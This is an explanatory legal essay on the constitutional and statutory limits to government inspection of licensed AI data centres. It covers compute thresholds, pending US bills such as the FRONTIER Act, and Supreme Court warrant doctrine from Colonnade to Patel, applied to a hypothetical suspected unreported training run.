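# Legal challenges to government inspection of licensed AI data centres

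## What compute inspectors would do inside a data centre

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Several proposals for governing advanced AI would require large data centres to hold a licence and would let a public body, a compute monitoring agency, check how their chips are used. The agency would be constrained by constitutional limits on searches, human rights protection for business premises and private data, and the rule that officials have only the powers a statute gives them. How far those limits reach depends a good deal on what the inspectors do on site.

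Regulators focus on chips because they are physical. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in an afternoon, whereas a large stock of chips needs a building, a power supply and cooling, and an official can count it. Training a frontier model also takes a large number of chips. One common threshold for a "frontier" model is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, reaching the threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months for 30,000 chips. Fewer chips are needed with newer models, but training at this scale still requires a large facility.

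Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build their account of inspection on this fact in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They limit inspection to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that smaller users can be left alone. They also concede that even if an inspector could prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, that number may not have much to do with the danger. This will matter to a judge who must weigh an intrusion against its purpose.

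The company that runs the data centre (the operator) would hold a licence for that facility. The licence conditions might cover the number and type of chips on site, notice before the operator adds or moves any, records of who rented which machines, and a duty to report very large jobs. They could also include consent to inspection. That consent would matter a great deal legally, and lawyers disagree about how far a company can waive its rights in exchange for a permit. The operator's customers, whose data and computing jobs are on the machines, would not have signed any agreement with the agency.

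### What an inspector could reach

There are four layers to a data centre, and they differ in how much they reveal and in who has a right to object.

Inspectors would first walk through the building, where they could count the racks, look at the power supply and compare both with what the operator declared. The walk-through would reveal few secrets beyond the layout and the security arrangements.

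Next, the inspector examines the chips by reading serial numbers, checking whether anyone has altered the software built into them, or attaching a measuring device. This may mean touching or stopping machines that a customer is paying for.

The operator's logs record which customer had which machines and when, how much power the machines drew and how much data moved between them. The logs belong to the operator, but they contain a lot of information about the customers. A competitor could infer from them when a new model is coming.

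The innermost layer consists of customers' code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). It contains the best evidence, but also trade secrets and the private records of people who do not know the data centre exists.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into two questions, which correspond fairly well to the layers. The first is whether any computing has gone undeclared, which inspectors can help to rule out by counting chips and checking buildings. The second is whether a declared job was what the customer claimed. To answer that, inspectors need the logs, and sometimes the customer's own code and model.

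### Five kinds of inspection

An announced visit gives the operator days or weeks to prepare. This does little harm to a chip count, since 30,000 chips are hard to move in a week. But an announced visit is a poor way to catch a forbidden job in progress, because the operator or the customer can stop the job before inspectors arrive.

A surprise visit lets inspectors see the machines before the operator can change or hide anything. It also creates a legal problem, because the operator has no time to go to a judge before the inspection. Most of the argument about warrants is about this trade-off.

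The agency can demand records without entering the data centre. It writes to the operator and asks for logs, contracts or invoices by a certain date. The operator has time to object, so courts can supervise this kind of inspection with the least damage to its purpose.

Continuous monitoring uses equipment instead of visiting inspectors. The agency may watch the racks through cameras, or receive automatic measurements (telemetry) from the chips and the building. Baker and colleagues describe three technical routes: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. Unlike a visit, monitoring has no natural end, and those who made the older law on searches had little reason to consider inspections that continue indefinitely.

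The challenge inspection comes from arms control. One party to a treaty suspects a breach at a particular site in another's territory and asks for inspectors to go there at short notice. The site may be undeclared, in which case it has no licence and its owner has not consented to inspection. The owner may be a company with no connection to AI.

Baker and colleagues judge that people could probably get round the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done, while staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. If they are right, the first compute inspectors will work mainly by visiting sites, reading documents and asking questions. There is more case law on this kind of inspection than on any other.

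### The position in December 2026

No US agency licenses data centres for the computing they do or sends inspectors to see how the chips are used. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, which is product supervision rather than data-centre licensing.

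Export controls are the closest thing to compute regulation that the US government has in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has also announced that some overseas cloud companies must verify where its chips are. This is a form of compute monitoring, but Nvidia imposes it by contract.

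The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its co-sponsors include Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would regulate developers who train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. It would license the private firms that check on those developers, but it would not license data centres.

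Larger developers face more checking. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Auditors and verifiers get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer may require auditors to read records on its premises and forbid them to take copies. It may also impose narrowly drawn security rules on verifiers, who must then disclose any serious limit on their access. A developer that shuts a verifier out could have to pay up to $1 million a day.

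The bill would give verifiers "timely access upon request", not a right of surprise entry. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes their access as available "at any time", but a court would read the bill itself. Government officials could not enter a data centre, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment whenever one seemed necessary. Both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. Constitutional limits on searches might still apply, since American courts sometimes treat a private party as the government's agent when the law compels the search.

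A company that only rents out machines is not a developer under the FRONTIER Act, so it would not owe these duties. Large developers must file a statement that lists their owners and offices, but they need not list their data centres. The bill's emergency power could still apply to an operator. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer. That would probably include an operator who kept the machines running after receiving a copy of the order. The penalties run to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, ten years in prison.

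The bill has not become law, and its text may change. The House referred it to two committees, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors as of mid-November. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

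Two other bills come closer to full inspection. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require its permission for work on advanced AI. Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). A power that broad would invite most of the legal challenges an inspection law can face. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight, and the bill would still need his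 signature or a veto override. Sanders's earlier bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres would give the Energy Department inspection and subpoena powers to verify data about each site, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

### Legal terms

A warrant is a judge's advance written permission for a search. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, it must rest on probable cause and describe the place officials may search and the things they may seize. In a criminal case, probable cause means facts that make it fairly likely that the place contains evidence of a crime. The judge normally hears only the officials' side.

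An administrative warrant is the version for inspections that check compliance with rules. The US Supreme Court introduced it in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), after San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The agency need not suspect anyone in particular. It has to show the judge that a reasonable plan led it to this address, for instance a schedule under which it visits every licensed facility once a year. (In American immigration law the same phrase means a paper that an official signs without any judge. That is a different thing.)

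Prior review, which American courts call precompliance review, lets a company have a neutral decision-maker examine a demand before it has to comply. Unlike in an ordinary warrant application, the company can argue its side. An operator who receives a demand for two years of logs could ask a judge to narrow it, and would face no penalty for withholding the logs until the judge ruled.

In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted within the law, usually after the agency has made a decision. The court asks whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and had adequate reasons, but it does not decide the matter afresh. The timing of review can matter as much as the standard the court applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would begin as a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it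 until a final order followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems that ordinary review would never be available.

European courts, and many others, require any intrusion on a right to be proportionate. The measure must pursue a lawful aim and be capable of advancing it, no less intrusive measure may work as well, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. Copying a customer's model would fail this test if a power meter could establish whether a training run took place. American law has no general proportionality test, though judges weigh some of the same factors when they decide whether a search was reasonable.

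A facial challenge attacks an inspection law as written. The challenger need not wait for inspectors to behave badly, but must usually show that the law is invalid in all or nearly all the situations it governs. An as-applied challenge attacks only one use of the law and leaves the law in force for other uses.

### A hypothetical data centre

Suppose an operator runs a licensed data centre with 45,000 H100-class chips and rents them to three customers. A hospital group uses 5,000 to read medical scans and keeps patient records on site. A legal search company uses 10,000 to search law firms' confidential files. The remaining 30,000 go to an AI developer, which has told the operator that it is serving finished models to paying users.

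The licence requires the operator to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and the operator has reported none. But the building's monthly power readings show the developer's section running close to full load, day and night, for fourteen weeks. This suggests training, because demand from users normally rises and falls with the hour. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, fourteen weeks of training would come to about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the reporting threshold. At 35 per cent, it would come to 0.89 × 10²⁶, which the operator would not have to report. The agency therefore has reason to suspect an unreported run but cannot prove there was one. The operator cannot tell either, because the developer encrypts its work and the operator's logs record only which machines ran, when, and how much data passed between them.

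The agency wants to enter without notice and count the chips. It also wants to collect eighteen months of logs for all three of the operator's customers, tap the cables in the developer's section for sixty days, and copy the developer's code and model. The hospital group and the legal search company object because their files share storage and network equipment with the developer's. The statute lets inspectors enter a licensed facility "at any reasonable time" and examine "relevant records". It does not mention a judge, and it sets a fine for operators who refuse. The agency has given the operator 24 hours to comply.

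## The case for inspecting licence holders without a warrant

The agency in this example wants to inspect without a warrant, and its best argument in an American court is the exception for closely regulated businesses. These are trades under such heavy official supervision that their owners should expect inspections. A warrant for a routine inspection shows the owner that the visit is lawful and how far it may go, and it keeps inspectors from choosing targets as they please. Supporters of the exception argue that a well-drafted statute can do both for every licence holder, while letting inspectors arrive before anyone can hide the evidence.

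### Four cases

The U.S. Supreme Court began to develop the exception in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party in a New York catering hall noticed a possible breach of the liquor tax law. Agents returned during another party, looked round the cellar without the manager's consent and asked to see the locked liquor store. The company's president asked whether they had a warrant and refused to unlock the store. An agent broke the lock, and they seized bottles they apparently suspected had been refilled.

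The justices agreed that Congress could authorise liquor inspections without a warrant. English law had let officials enter brewhouses on demand since 1660, and Congress gave its officers similar powers in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the company won, because Congress had set a $500 fine for refusing entry and had not authorised anyone to break locks.

The imagined compute statute also provides only a fine, so under *Colonnade* its inspectors could not force their way in. The Chief Justice objected in dissent that $500 was the price of four or five cases of spirits, and that a dealer with a storeroom full of illegal liquor would just pay it. An operator hiding a large training run would do the same. Daily penalties on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's would be harder to treat as a business expense.

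Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), extended the exception to guns. A Treasury agent and a city policeman had inspected the books of a pawnbroker with a federal licence to sell sporting weapons, then asked him to unlock his gun storeroom. When he asked for a warrant, the agent showed him the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorised inspections. He replied, "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay." In the storeroom, the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the pawnbroker had no licence to possess.

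The justices upheld the search, although federal gun control was much younger than liquor control. They contrasted the search with building inspections, for which the court had required warrants in 1967. An owner cannot easily hide a breach of the building code or fix it quickly, so an inspector loses little by going to a judge first. The justices thought gun inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to deter anyone.

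The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned stone quarries. In July 1978 a federal inspector went to check whether the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company had corrected 25 safety and health violations. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let him continue without a warrant. The inspector issued a citation, and the Secretary of Labor sued for a court order barring further refusals.

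Dewey could cite a recent precedent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the court had required warrants for general workplace safety inspections, because the workplace safety law covered almost every employer and let officials decide whom to visit and when. The mine safety law was much more specific. Inspectors had to visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and the government published the standards they would apply. The law also prohibited forced entry, so if an owner turned inspectors away, they had to go to court, where the owner could argue that the search was unlawful or ask for protection of trade secrets. The justices found it hard to see what protection a warrant would add.

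The broadest version of the exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. Burger* (1987). In November 1982, five officers from the New York police's Auto Crimes Division entered Joseph Burger's scrapyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his licence and for the "police book" in which dismantlers had to record vehicles and parts. Burger had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts in the yard, checked them on a police computer, and arrested him after learning that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen.

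New York's highest court struck down the inspection law as a device for gathering criminal evidence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that a state may fight car theft through both regulation and criminal law, that an inspection remains lawful if it turns up evidence of a crime, and that police officers may carry it out. It also set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

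1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must make clear to owners that officials will inspect them and for what purpose, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

State agencies may have less power than federal ones to inspect without a warrant. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the exception applied in *Burger* under the state constitution. That ruling would not bind a federal compute agency, but it would be a serious obstacle for one that New York set up.

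### Whether a new industry can qualify

The three conditions matter only if the business is closely regulated, and data centres have no history of inspection for the computing they do. The Supreme Court has also put few industries in that category. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, it counted only liquor, guns, mines and scrapyards when it refused to add hotels in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

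The agency's best answer is *Dewey*. Congress had brought stone quarries under federal inspection only in 1966, but the justices rejected the company's argument that a trade without a long tradition of regulation could not fall within the exception. They looked mainly at how pervasive and regular the regulation was, and treated its age as one factor, though often an important one. If age were decisive, they wrote, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however carefully Congress designed the programme.

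The dates in *Burger* help the agency even more, because the inspection power was about three years old when New York used it on Burger in 1982. The state had passed its law on vehicle dismantlers in 1973 and added the power in 1979.

An operator could still distinguish both cases. The remark about nuclear power was only an illustration, since no nuclear plant was before the court. In *Burger* the justices also treated the scrapyard as a new branch of the second-hand trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. Data centres did not grow out of a trade with such a history. The closest comparison is perhaps the commercial warehouse, and the court required a warrant to inspect one in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). Mining also had a notorious record of deaths and injuries when Congress acted, whereas the gravest dangers of frontier training are still largely forecasts. Those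 dangers would come from the use of the finished model, often far from the building where the developer trained it.

A legislature could strengthen the case for warrantless inspection by regulating data centres in detail. The New York law required dismantlers to register, pay a fee, keep a police book and display their registration number, or face penalties. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, called this the barest of schemes. He pointed out that New York City imposed similar or stricter rules on bowling alleys, locksmiths and pavement cafés, and that citing the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation would be circular. He also noted that the state had no rules on a scrapyard's premises, equipment or methods. A compute statute could meet his objection with detailed rules requiring operators to maintain physical security, keep registers of chips, give notice before moving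 them and report large training runs.

Lower courts have applied the exception more broadly than the Supreme Court has. Levine, Nash and Schapiro, in *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure* (2024), list decisions that applied it to rabbit dealers, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and commercial fisheries, a trend they find worrying. A judge who followed those decisions could easily extend the exception to a licensed AI data centre. But the decisions all predate *Patel*, and a court today would probably require a clearer danger than a barbershop presents.

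### Applying the three conditions

The government should be able to show a substantial interest. In *Burger*, it was enough that thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in New York in 1976, at a cost of over $225 million, and that the state could rationally believe scrapyards provided a market for them. Preventing the secret training of a dangerous model is at least as important. The argument is weakest, as Baker and colleagues concede, in linking the danger to the 10²⁶ threshold. Judges in these four cases mostly left that kind of question to legislators, so an objection to the threshold would probably fail.

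Whether warrantless entry is necessary depends on what the inspectors want to see. Chips, like defects in a building, are hard to remove quickly, so an agency that only wanted to count them could usually get a warrant first. A training run, like a gun, can be gone before the inspectors arrive, and someone with the right access can delete the logs. An agency that wants to catch a run in progress therefore has a good argument for inspecting unannounced.

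Brennan answered that judges can preserve surprise by issuing a warrant without telling the owner. But the Court reasoned in *Biswell* that a warrant flexible enough to allow frequent inspections at unpredictable times would give the owner negligible protection. In *Dewey* it also deferred to Congress, which had concluded that mine owners could easily hide hazards if warned. Legislators who want the same deference should put evidence on the record about how quickly a data centre can erase the traces of a job. The agency should then act consistently with that evidence. In the example it has given the operator 24 hours to comply, which is enough time for the operator to hide a good deal and for the agency to ask a judge for a warrant.

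The hardest condition to meet is that the statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which depends partly on its wording. The imagined law lets inspectors enter "at any reasonable time" and examine "relevant records". The court upheld the gun law, which used similar language in requiring dealers to make records available "at all reasonable times". But it required a warrant under the workplace safety law, which allowed inspections at "reasonable times" and within "reasonable limits". The gun law covered a single licensed trade and specified what inspectors could examine, whereas the workplace law covered almost everyone. A compute statute would have the advantage of covering one licensed industry, but it would need better clauses on four subjects.

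The statute could require two inspections a year at every licensed facility, with a follow-up after any violation. This would copy the mine law, which also required visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days to mines that produced explosive gas. Legislators could add an extra inspection whenever a facility's power use stayed above a published level for a set number of weeks without a matching report. The fourteen weeks of near-constant load in the example would then trigger an inspection under a rule the operator already knew. A cap on routine visits would also help, although the court said in *Burger* that a statute can be valid without one if it limits discretion in other ways.

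**Scope.** A clause that lets inspectors see "relevant records" is risky because the inspector decides what is relevant. The New York law limited officers to the records that dismantlers had to keep and the vehicles and parts those records covered. A compute statute could do the same by listing the chips, their serial numbers, the power readings and the logs that the licence requires. The agency could then count the developer's chips and read the required logs, but not copy its model or tap its cables for sixty days. Even a narrow clause leaves room for dispute. The officers at Burger's yard also checked the numbers on a wheelchair and a walking frame, and the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the inspection's scope covered that.

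New York allowed inspections only during a scrapyard's regular business hours. Data centres run all night, so the same rule would not limit when inspectors could enter them. The data centre statute could set weekday hours for routine visits and allow entry at other times only for a listed reason, such as the power trigger, and with the operator's staff present.

**Discretion.** The police chose Burger's yard from a list and could not explain why they went there that day. A majority of the justices tolerated this, but Brennan thought it showed the arbitrariness that warrants are meant to prevent. Choosing facilities by rota, random draw or published triggers would satisfy both the majority and Brennan. The statute could also limit entry to trained inspectors who hand over a written statement of the reason for the visit. If the operator refused entry, the agency should have to sue, as the mine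 inspectors did, so that a judge could protect customers' secrets. In *Marshall v. Stoudt's Ferry Preparation Co.* (1979), a court ordered mine inspectors to keep a company's trade secrets confidential.

The imagined statute has none of these limits. It does not specify how often inspectors may visit or how they choose a facility, so a court could well treat it like the workplace safety law and require a warrant.

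The operator might also argue that the visit is really a criminal investigation, because the agency already suspects an unreported run. The court noted in *Dewey* that officials who search a business for evidence of crime need an ordinary warrant. This argument should not defeat an inspection for a breach of the licence. Even Brennan accepted searches for a concrete administrative violation, and he objected in *Burger* because the officers had already found every violation the scheme contained before they began checking for stolen parts. The agency's case would be weaker if it had already established that the operator broke the reporting rule and kept searching for evidence to give prosecutors.

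### The licence as consent

The agency has another argument, which does not depend on the three conditions. Nobody has to run a licensed data centre, so an operator who accepts a permit with an inspection clause has agreed to inspections and has no grounds to object to them. The justices made a similar point in *Biswell*, observing that a gun dealer takes a federal licence knowing that officials will inspect his records and stock.

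Business groups sometimes accept this reasoning. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, a 2021 case about union organisers' access to private land, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief* argued that admitting government inspectors is often a reasonable condition of a licence. The Chamber had a tactical reason to concede this, because it wanted to assure the justices that a ruling for the landowners would not disrupt ordinary inspections.

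The legal scholar William Stuntz, as summarised by Levine and colleagues, offered a more careful defence of such bargains. A government that cannot make surprise inspections may do something harsher, such as sending auditors every day. Stuntz thought that making inspections a condition is reasonable if an innocent business would prefer them to the harsher measure. An honest operator would probably prefer two visits a year to a ban on large data centres. But the argument works only when the harsher measure is a credible threat, and Congress has not passed such a ban.

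Opponents rely on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit it is free to refuse them. The Supreme Court reasoned a century ago in *Frost v. Railroad Commission* that if a state could demand one right in exchange for its favour, it could demand them all. In *Sokolov v. Village of Freeport* (1981), the New York Court of Appeals applied similar reasoning to housing, holding that a village could not penalise a landlord who rented out property without first consenting to a warrantless inspection.

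Consent is also hard to find where the business is older than the licence. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Dewey*, argued that a quarry owner could hardly have agreed to restrictions that Congress imposed after he entered the trade. Many data centre operators would be in the same position when a licensing law took effect.

Recent litigation over falconry has given licence holders a way to challenge an inspection condition before any inspector visits. California requires falconers to certify every year that they agree to unannounced inspections of their facilities, equipment and birds. In the Ninth Circuit's *Stavrianoudakis v. USFWS* (2024), two of three judges held that having to sign the certificate was itself an injury, so the falconers could challenge the condition even though no inspector had visited under the current rules. All three agreed that the falconers could not yet challenge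 the inspection power directly, because they had not shown that a visit was likely. The court did not decide whether the condition was lawful. A data centre operator in California could cite the ruling to challenge a similar condition as soon as it had to sign its licence.

When a court reaches that question, both arguments are likely to depend on whether the inspection is reasonable. An operator gives up no right by agreeing to a warrantless visit that meets the conditions in *Burger*, and its agreement may not be enough to make a visit lawful if those conditions are not met. In a case about bail, the Ninth Circuit held that a search must be reasonable even if the person has signed an agreement to it, although the agreement is a factor in deciding whether it is reasonable. In *Biswell*, too, the search was lawful because a valid statute authorised it, regardless of whether the pawnbroker's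 reluctant "okay" amounted to consent. An inspection clause gives the operator clear notice, but the agency should not count on it to make up for a badly drafted statute.

Levine and colleagues want courts to examine these bargains more closely. They point out that Biswell's lawyers raised the unconstitutional conditions argument and the justices ignored it. Under their proposal, the government would have to show that an inspection scheme is germane to its purpose and proportionate to the burden on the owner. They accept that many business owners would still lose. A federal appeals court similarly held that New York could not make a horse-racing licence depend on consent to searches of dormitories. By the same reasoning, a compute licence could require the operator to let inspectors count its chips, but probably not to open the confidential files that law firms store with the legal search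 company.

### Inspectors who stay on site

Nuclear power and meat production are the closest working models for a strong inspection regime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed resident inspectors at them since the late 1970s. These inspectors have offices on site and follow daily operations and maintenance. The commission's rules have long required plants to give inspectors who meet the security and radiation requirements the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

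Meat inspection goes further. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, Agriculture Department inspectors examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. They can enter every part of the plant, day or night, whether or not it is operating. The department can stop production by withdrawing its inspectors, because the company cannot lawfully sell the meat without their approval.

Neither industry is on the Supreme Court's short list, so these examples are better evidence of what is practical than of what the Constitution allows. The reference to nuclear power in *Dewey* does suggest that the justices would have approved a carefully designed inspection programme for that industry. Several federal appeals courts have also applied *Biswell* to inspections under the food and drug law, according to Open Casebook.

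If a compute inspector were resident at the site, the operator would have no time to prepare for a visit, and officials would not have to decide each time whom to inspect. The inspector could compare the chips with the register every week and notice within days if the developer's section was running at full load. Because only large facilities would need a licence, the agency might need relatively few resident inspectors.

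The comparison with meat and nuclear inspection is weaker when it comes to what the inspector can see. A meat inspector can recognise a diseased carcass and a nuclear inspector can read a pressure gauge, but an inspector in a data centre sees the same machines whether they are training a model or serving one to users. Meat inspectors also approve each carcass, and ordinary computing would have no equivalent unless the law made customers seek permission before every large job. Private companies have also always needed a federal licence to run a nuclear power plant, but they have built data centres for decades without one.

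The greatest difference is that a data centre holds a great deal of other people's information. The court approved gun inspections partly because they posed only a limited threat to the dealer's own privacy. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, argues that inspections of companies that hold personal data reveal far more than the searches for which judges designed the exception, and that the people whose data is inspected often have no right to object. He describes how New York's taxi regulator released trip records in 2014 after trying to remove identifying details. A computer scientist recovered those details, and a graduate student then traced celebrities' journeys using photographs of them getting into taxis. A resident inspector with unrestricted access to the storage that the hospital group shares with the developer could read patients' records every day, and the patients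 would probably never know.

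## The case for review by a judge before entry

People who want a judge to approve inspections in advance mostly accept that inspections may be necessary. They object to inspectors deciding alone which site to visit, when, and how much to look at. A careful statute can narrow those choices, but a site manager still has to take the inspector's word that a visit is within the limits, and risks a fine for guessing wrong. In the example, the operator has 24 hours to decide whether eighteen months of logs on three customers are "relevant records". Supporters of prior review would have a judge decide, and would make the agency explain why it chose that site. They see this as the ordinary rule in American law, with exceptions for liquor, guns, mines and scrapyards.

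### Camara, See and Barlow's

Until 1967 the Supreme Court let officials make inspections like these without a warrant if they behaved reasonably. According to Justia, one reason the Court gave was that judges would have to apply the warrant rules as strictly to an inspection as to a criminal search. A housing department that visits every building in a district could rarely meet that standard, since it has no reason to suspect most of the owners.

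*Camara* removed the difficulty. Judge Hartz recounted its facts in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a Tenth Circuit case about a dog kennel. The manager of a San Francisco apartment building told an inspector on a routine annual visit that Roland Camara, the ground-floor tenant, was living in space where the occupancy permit did not allow residential use. Camara turned away the inspector and the officials who tried again later. The city prosecuted him, relying on an ordinance that let its employees enter any building "at reasonable times", almost the same wording as the imagined compute statute.

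The justices held that Camara could insist on a warrant. Without one, they reasoned, a tenant cannot tell whether the housing code requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. They also thought it odd that the Constitution should protect people fully only when officials suspected them of a crime. But they lowered the standard for the warrant, so that a judge could grant one based on the time since the last visit, the type of building, or the condition of the area. Officials could still enter without a warrant in an emergency.

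In *See*, decided alongside *Camara*, a Seattle warehouse owner appealed against his conviction for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The justices extended the warrant requirement to business premises, but they allowed an agency to issue its own demand for records, provided the owner could ask a court to review it before facing a penalty.

In *Barlow's*, the court considered whether businesses had lost this protection because the government now regulated nearly all of them. A workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing company. He had no complaint about the company and no warrant, and the general manager turned him away. The government argued that federal rules on minimum wages and maximum hours already covered every interstate business, so owners should expect inspectors. The court disagreed, because those rules had never involved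 officials in working conditions in nearly as much detail as the safety law did. If wage and hour rules had been enough, the exception would have covered most of the economy. Justia takes the ruling to mean that a legislature could not extend regulation to a business and then use that regulation to justify inspections without a warrant, although the court retreated from that in the quarry case three years later.

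The three dissenting justices in *Barlow's* would have asked only whether the inspection was reasonable. They objected that a warrant without ordinary probable cause dilutes the constitutional text. Their objection has merit, because a judge who sees only an inspection timetable has few grounds for refusing a warrant. But even a weak warrant requirement makes the agency write the timetable down and keep to it.

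### How an administrative warrant works

The agency begins with an inspection plan that sets neutral criteria for choosing sites. Kansas has an unusually clear plan for inspecting kennels, although it uses it for visits without a warrant. Inspectors return after 15 to 24 months if a kennel passed its last three inspections, after 9 to 18 months if it passed its last two, and after 3 to 12 months if it failed either of its last two. They may also make an extra visit after a violation, a complaint, a change of owner or a late licence renewal. A compute agency could borrow this structure and include the power trigger among the reasons for an extra visit.

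When a site is due for inspection under the plan, an official swears to the facts before a judge. The judge checks that the statute authorises the inspection, that the plan is reasonable and that the site falls within it. Nobody has to notify the operator of the application. If the judge agrees, he or she issues a warrant stating the place and what the inspectors may examine, and they bring it with them.

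Many inspectors ask the owner first and go to a judge only if the owner refuses. Kennel laws in Colorado and Iowa follow this approach by requiring either consent or an administrative warrant. In *Barlow's*, the court expected most owners to consent, so it did not think requiring warrants would burden inspectors or judges much.

The agency in the example should have little trouble getting a warrant to count the developer's chips and read the logs for its section, because fourteen weeks of near-constant load is better evidence than a scheduled inspection date. The judge might well ask why inspectors also need the hospital group's logs. A warrant to copy the developer's model should be harder to get. The court accepted a lower standard of cause partly because a routine inspection of a property's physical condition is less hostile than a police search, and copying a company's most valuable secret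 goes beyond such an inspection.

An administrative warrant also stops being enough once officials are building a prosecution. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) the court held that investigators could use one to find out how a fire had started, and that prosecutors could use any evidence of arson the investigators found. But once investigators had probable cause to believe the fire was arson, they needed a criminal warrant for further access to gather evidence for a trial. A compute inspector who discovered forged logs and wanted to return for proof of who had forged them would likewise need a criminal warrant.

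### The hotel registers

The leading modern case is about hotel guest registers, and a data centre's closest equivalent is its operator's logs. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), motel operators and a lodging association challenged a city ordinance that made hotels record details of each guest's identity, vehicle, stay and payment. Hotels had to keep these records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could be jailed for six months and fined $1,000.

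The motel operators sued in 2003 over the duty to hand over their registers on demand. They did not object to keeping the registers, and both sides agreed to argue only about the ordinance as written. The city won at trial and before a three-judge appeal panel, then lost before a larger panel of the same appeals court. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the city by five votes to four.

Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority that a hotel owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review an officer's demand before facing any penalty for refusing it. Otherwise, even if the police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the owner could refuse the next search only by risking arrest. The majority did not say exactly what form the review must take. An officer could fill in an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form that requires no probable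 cause, and the few owners who objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. In 2002 the Justice Department had counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas, which the majority took as a sign that agencies can work with them.

For the hotels, prior review might look more like a subpoena, as Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) pointed out soon after the ruling. This would suit a compute agency that only wants logs. It could send the same letter as in the example, with a right to object and no fine until someone has ruled on the objection. To walk round the machine halls, the agency would still need a warrant under *Barlow's* if the operator refused entry.

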